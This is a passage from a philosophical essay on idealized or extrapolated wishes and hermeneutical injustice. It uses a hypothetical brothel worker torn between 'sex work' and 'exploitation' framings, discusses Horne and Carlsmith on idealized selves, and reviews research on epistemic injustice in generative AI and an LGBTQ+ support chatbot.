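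Each concept fits a different kind of law. Sweden made it a crime to buy sex in 1999, but not to sell it. New Zealand decriminalized both in 2003. In 2014, a tribunal there awarded damages to a sex worker after the man running her brothel sexually harassed her. She could use the Ithaca concept of sexual harassment because the law treated sex work as a job. Someone who regards prostitution as exploitation might ask why the manager's conduct counted as harassment but the clients' did not.

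Suppose Nina works in a brothel to pay off a debt. The manager fines her when she turns a client away. She is ashamed and blames only herself. At present she wants to clear the debt and avoid the police.

If we extrapolate her wishes with the concept of sex work, she may compare the fines with what other employers can do to their staff. She will then want a contract, the right to refuse a client, and somewhere to complain. She won't want the police to arrest her clients, because she lives on what they pay. If we use the concept of exploitation instead, she may decide that she agreed to all this only because of the debt, and that the fines are a small part of what is wrong. She will then want help to leave, and may want the clients prosecuted. Either concept could relieve some of her shame, and with either she would still want the police to leave her alone. But the two concepts could lead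 her to opposite wishes about prosecuting her clients, and the law can't satisfy both.

More facts would help. If prosecuting clients drove away the safer ones and left the dangerous ones, even a Nina who felt exploited might not want prosecutions. But such facts don't settle whether paid sex is itself an injury when a woman agrees to it only for the money.

We can't avoid the choice by withholding both concepts. Nina already has a concept for her situation, which she learned from other people: that of a woman who has disgraced herself. If we add only facts, she will interpret them with that concept. This is Velleman's objection again, since she has to receive the facts under some description.

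### Groups with a grievance

Hunters and anti-Islamic campaigners have also claimed that the public lacks the concepts to understand them. Before the ban on fox-hunting in 2005, the British pro-hunting lobby presented itself as an oppressed minority. According to Romdenh-Romluc, it argued that the hunt was an ancient rite that brought country people together, and that a city-dwelling government had no experience of it. The English Defence League (EDL) said it was defending English culture against the encroachment of Islam, and gave the availability of halal meat as an example.

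We might exclude these claims because nobody lacks the concepts. The public knows what a tradition is and what a human rights organization is, but denies that badger-baiting is a legitimate tradition or that the EDL is a human rights organization. Romdenh-Romluc replies by imagining a society where doctors briefly recognize postnatal depression, until sceptics persuade everyone that it is a myth. People there still know the concept, but they blame depressed mothers just as Wendy Sanford's husband blamed her. The mothers are no better off than Sanford was, so it can't matter much whether a society lacks a concept or refuses to apply one it has.

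Romdenh-Romluc also sees a difficulty in her own position. She is an academic appealing to the intuitions of other academics, who have more influence over shared concepts than most EDL members do. She may be using that influence when she denies that the EDL suffers an injustice. But she won't accept that it does suffer one, because anyone who recognizes an injustice ought to help put it right, which here would mean helping to spread anti-Islamic ideas.

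An extrapolation avoids part of this dilemma, because it can let a person consider a concept without promoting it to the public. A Londoner could learn to see the hunt as a rite and still want it banned. An EDL member would also learn more about British Muslims, and Romdenh-Romluc says the group is simply wrong about the threat they pose. But the member might keep the milder wish, which the EDL sometimes expressed, to protect an English way of life from a foreign one, and facts alone won't refute that wish.

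An appeal to harm will not always settle such disputes either. Romdenh-Romluc gives the example of the French authorities' regulation of the hijab. She thinks that wearing one is harmful or beneficial only in relation to a particular view of the world. She even allows that people might reasonably disagree about badger-baiting, because it helps to hold a community together. That seems too generous, since the badger-baiters could find another tradition to hold their community together.

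### Four rules for choosing

The table compares four rules that an extrapolation might follow.

| Which concepts the rule supplies | Nina's case | The EDL's concept of encroachment | A concept nobody has invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every concept | Both | Supplies it | Supplies it only if "every" means every possible concept |
| Those the affected group has made, or would make under fairer conditions | Depends on who belongs to the group | Supplies it, if having made it is enough | Supplies it if the group would invent it |
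| Those that survive open comparison with their rivals | Probably both | Probably leaves it out | Leaves it out until someone proposes it |
| Those the person asks for | Whatever she asks for | Supplies it to anyone who asks | Can supply it in answer to an open question |

Even the first rule leaves a choice to be made, because a person can attend to only a few concepts at a time, and whatever directs her attention will determine which ones. If we gave her all of them, we would face Rosati's doubt about whether the result was still her. Possible concepts are also endless, and most are useless, such as the concept of people who sell sex only on Tuesdays. Others might be valuable but beyond our understanding. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines,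 which carry out a computation it can't explain to him. He could create that world or one of happy puppies. The imagined version tells him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake, but he has no way to tell whether it has seen something precious or gone mad.

The second rule fits Fricker's view that the injustice lies in keeping people from helping to make concepts. But to apply it to Nina, we have to decide whose concepts count. Some women who sell sex campaign as "sex workers", while some who have left the trade call themselves survivors of it. "Sex work" will probably do better if we count only women still in the trade than if we also count those who have left. A feminist who thinks that prostitution lowers the standing of all women may want to count all women.

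Choosing the concept that the group would form under fairer conditions doesn't help much. If nobody were poor or in debt, fewer people would sell sex, and those who did would have other good options. They would probably think of it as work, and they might be right about themselves, but their concept could fit Nina badly. The rule would also exclude some useful concepts that come from outside the group, such as the concept of abuse, which abused children can rarely form for themselves.

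The third rule would probably exclude the EDL's stronger claims, since they hold up badly when people check them. It wouldn't decide between Nina's two concepts, because neither has replaced the other in more than forty years of argument. It can also give the wrong result. In Romdenh-Romluc's imaginary society, the sceptical doctors may have won what looked like an open debate because the mothers had little say in it. So the comparison has to include the people whom the concept describes, and people must be able to reconsider a concept that has lost.

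The fourth rule gives the best protection against imposing an interpretation. It can still work when people can't name the concept they lack, because they can ask an open question, as Sanford did. But Nina is ashamed and may never ask, and other people may ask only for concepts that flatter them. A badger-baiter would welcome a better word for his tradition but is unlikely to ask for a fuller concept of cruelty. When a person's wishes affect others, that person shouldn't be the only one to decide which concepts shape those wishes.

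Combining the last two rules seems better than using any one of the four. When someone has asked an open question about her own life, the procedure could offer her the concepts that have survived comparison, including the main rivals. Nina would then be offered both "sex work" and "exploitation", and we would still have to work out what she would want once she had them.

### Does it matter which she hears first?

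When someone learns two facts by conditionalization, she reaches the same probabilities whichever fact comes first. When she hears of new hypotheses, the order can matter. Suppose Nina starts out certain that her troubles are her own fault. Whenever she hears a new explanation, she gives it a probability of 0.3 and, as Karni and Vierø propose, keeps the ratios between the old ones fixed. If she first hears that the trouble is a badly run workplace, she gives that explanation 0.3 and her own fault 0.7. If she then hears that the trouble is that men can buy her, she gives this explanation 0.3 too, which lowers her own fault to 0.49 and the workplace to 0.21. She now thinks exploitation is a likelier explanation than the workplace, but only because she heard it second, and in the reverse order she would think the workplace likelier.

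A careful person would notice this and reconsider both explanations together. Real people may also make the opposite mistake and stick with the explanation they heard first. A procedure can try both orders and check whether Nina ends up wanting the same thing. If she doesn't, it could average the two results, which would give each new explanation 0.255. The average treats the concepts equally, but it doesn't describe what Nina would think after hearing them in either order.

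An example from Carlsmith shows that the problem isn't only about probabilities. He imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would make her an egoist too. She may call this brainwashing now, but after reading the novel she would call it insight. Asking her afterwards therefore can't settle whether her idealized self should read it.

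### Which ideal self has authority?

Nina now has at least two well-informed selves who disagree. In a 2022 *Synthese* article, Alex Horne argues that anyone who bases a person's reasons on her idealized wishes faces this problem, which he calls underdetermination. His example is Greenie, who wants good health, close relationships and an interesting life, and has a very strong desire to protect the environment. A fully informed Greenie might become a conservationist, a climate scientist, or a banker who invests in green technology. She might also become an eco-terrorist who enjoys planning attacks and is fond of her fellow terrorists. More information wouldn't help us choose between these selves, because each is already fully informed.

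One solution is to follow the ideal self who is most like the actual person. Horne objects that we don't know how to measure likeness. We might count the values she would keep, or consider how strongly or how long she has held them. The actual self may also be badly mistaken, which was the reason for idealizing her. If Nina already thinks of the brothel as the place where she earns her money, likeness would favour "sex work" merely because she started closer to that idea.

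Another solution is to let the ideal selves vote, but then the result may depend on the voting system. Suppose there are five informed Ninas and three options. Three rank a contract first, help to leave second and no change last. The other two rank help to leave first, no change second and a contract last, because they think contracts make the trade respectable. If each votes only for her favourite, the contract wins by three votes to two. Horne also considers the Borda count, in which each voter here would give two points to her first choice and one to her second. Under that system, help to leave wins with 7 points to the contract's 6.

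Horne is fairly confident that somebody could find a suitable voting system. He mainly objects that the actual person could hardly ever work out the result, and might reasonably not care about it. The selves in the majority could have voted the same way for quite different reasons, some of which contradict one another.

Horne prefers to let the actual self choose. On his proposal, a person should follow the advice she would get from the ideal self she would pick if she knew about all of them. The ideal self is like a trustee whom she appoints but who uses its own judgement about what is good for her. Horne thinks she can have the final say, even though she is ignorant and muddled enough to need idealizing, because idealization has already removed the options that rest on mistakes. The remaining options are all reasonable, so the choice is up to her.

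This respects Nina more than a vote would, but she can't choose between her two informed selves until she understands what each cares about, so someone must already have taught her both concepts, in some order. Her choice also has authority only over her own life. If she picks the self who wants clients prosecuted, that doesn't bind the woman in the next room, who may have picked the other.

Carlsmith agrees that the choice belongs to the actual person, but he doesn't think she has to accept any of her ideal selves. He doubts that there is one correct way to idealize her. The facts about the world don't pick one out, and her present opinions on this question may also conflict or be mistaken. Asking which method her idealized self would choose is circular, because we would already need a method of idealizing her, just as we would need to know the best voting system before we could use it to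 choose one. It isn't enough for a method to produce someone who approves of it, because brainwashing can do that.

Carlsmith concludes that you have to "actively create yourself", and that your hypothetical selves are only possible advisers. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can refuse to follow such a self, even if every method of idealization leads to it.

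On this view, people can still be wrong about many things. If Nina most wants to be safe, she may be mistaken about whether a contract would make her safer. Carlsmith also expects his possible selves to agree on a good deal, since hardly any of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks. Both informed Ninas want the debt gone and the police to leave her alone. Yudkowsky wanted his AI to act only where different people's extrapolated wishes agree, and the AI could apply the same restriction to different extrapolations of one person. It would then help Nina with the debt and the police. It could explain both concepts to her but would leave her to decide for herself about the clients.

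### Could a simulated group do the work?

If the procedure can simulate people working out concepts together, perhaps it doesn't need to choose the concepts itself. Yudkowsky's clause "had grown up farther together" seems to suggest this approach, and consciousness-raising groups did something similar.

But someone has to choose the members of a simulated group, whereas a real one consists of whoever turned up. Nina might meet other women from her brothel, women who have left the trade, or women who work for themselves. Even a dozen candidates allow 924 possible groups of six. We also have to decide who asks the questions and which country's laws the women live under, since women in Sweden and New Zealand would report different experiences.

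Read literally, Yudkowsky's clause is about all of humanity growing up together, not just a women's group, so it would include Nina's clients and her manager. The early consciousness-raising groups were for women only, and Nina might never mention the fines with her manager in the room. But without the clients, the group will have to guess at their motives.

Carlsmith discusses another kind of simulated group, in which many copies of one person argue, vote and bet with each other. This would give Nina more time and more criticism of her reasoning, but no new testimony, because all the copies would have the same past. A timid woman can learn from a bold one that men ignore them both, but she could not learn this from twelve copies of herself.

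The great advantage of a simulation over the groups of the 1970s would be that we could run it again with different members. If Nina's wishes came out the same with or without women who had left the trade, we would not need to worry about whether to include them. We could also include people whom the real groups tended to leave out. But the models would have to be accurate. If a system learned about women like Nina mainly from what other people had written about them, it might give the simulated women those people's concepts and then report that the women had developed the concepts themselves.

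### What current AI systems offer

No current system described here carries out the kind of extrapolation Yudkowsky had in mind. A chatbot responds to what someone has typed without first working out what she would want if she knew more. But these systems already pass concepts on to people, so the problem of choosing between conflicting concepts arises on a small scale.

Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, use the term "generative hermeneutical ignorance" for a system's failure to understand people's experience well enough to represent it fairly. Their example is a set of pictures made in 2023 with the image generator Midjourney, in which groups from different periods of history, including Aztec warriors next to Spanish conquistadors, take selfies with broad American smiles. They use "access injustice" for cases where people get worse information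 because of who they are. In one study they cite, GPT-3.5 gave lower average death counts for airstrikes on alleged Kurdish militants when asked in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language.

These examples are weak evidence about concepts, since the first is a single slideshow and the second concerns facts. Both also involve systems from 2023, so they reveal little about today's. Kay and colleagues' argument about training is more relevant. After a model has learned from a huge amount of text, its developers train it further to behave like a good assistant. Kay and colleagues warn that this further training can replace different voices with one that seems neutral but is really that of the dominant group. A model trained this way might always use "sex work", or always "prostitution", and present its choice as ordinary usage. Kay and colleagues also think that AI could help isolated people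 by offering other interpretations of their experiences, though not as a substitute for meeting and organizing with others.

Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing and Applying Meaning*, tried something like this with LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan. The country legalized same-sex marriage in May 2019, six months after a majority voted against it in a referendum, and its LGBTQ+ people still face a lot of hostility online. The researchers interviewed 10 people about how they dealt with this hostility, then held design workshops with 8 participants to develop a chatbot called Queerbot. It runs on a large language model and looks up relevant material in a separate collection before it answers. It has four modes, for reflection, validation, discussion and allyship. Finally, 11 people tried it.

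The researchers report that it helped participants reframe hostile posts and explore their identities. The reflections of 11 people can't show whether the benefit lasted, or whether a friend or a good website would have helped as much. The participants' view of its proper role is more informative. They wanted a collaborator to help them interpret and speak about their own experiences, not a proxy to do it for them.

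Queerbot comes closest to the second of the four rules, because members of the group helped to design it, but somebody still has to decide what goes into its collection. Chen and colleagues point out that research on technology for queer people has favoured a Western, "out-and-proud" idea of queer life, whereas in some other places people rely on privacy and try to meet obligations to their families. A young man in Taipei may want to tell his parents if he learns to think of his silence as being in the closet, but he may want to go on saying nothing if he learns to think of it as a way of keeping the peace at home.
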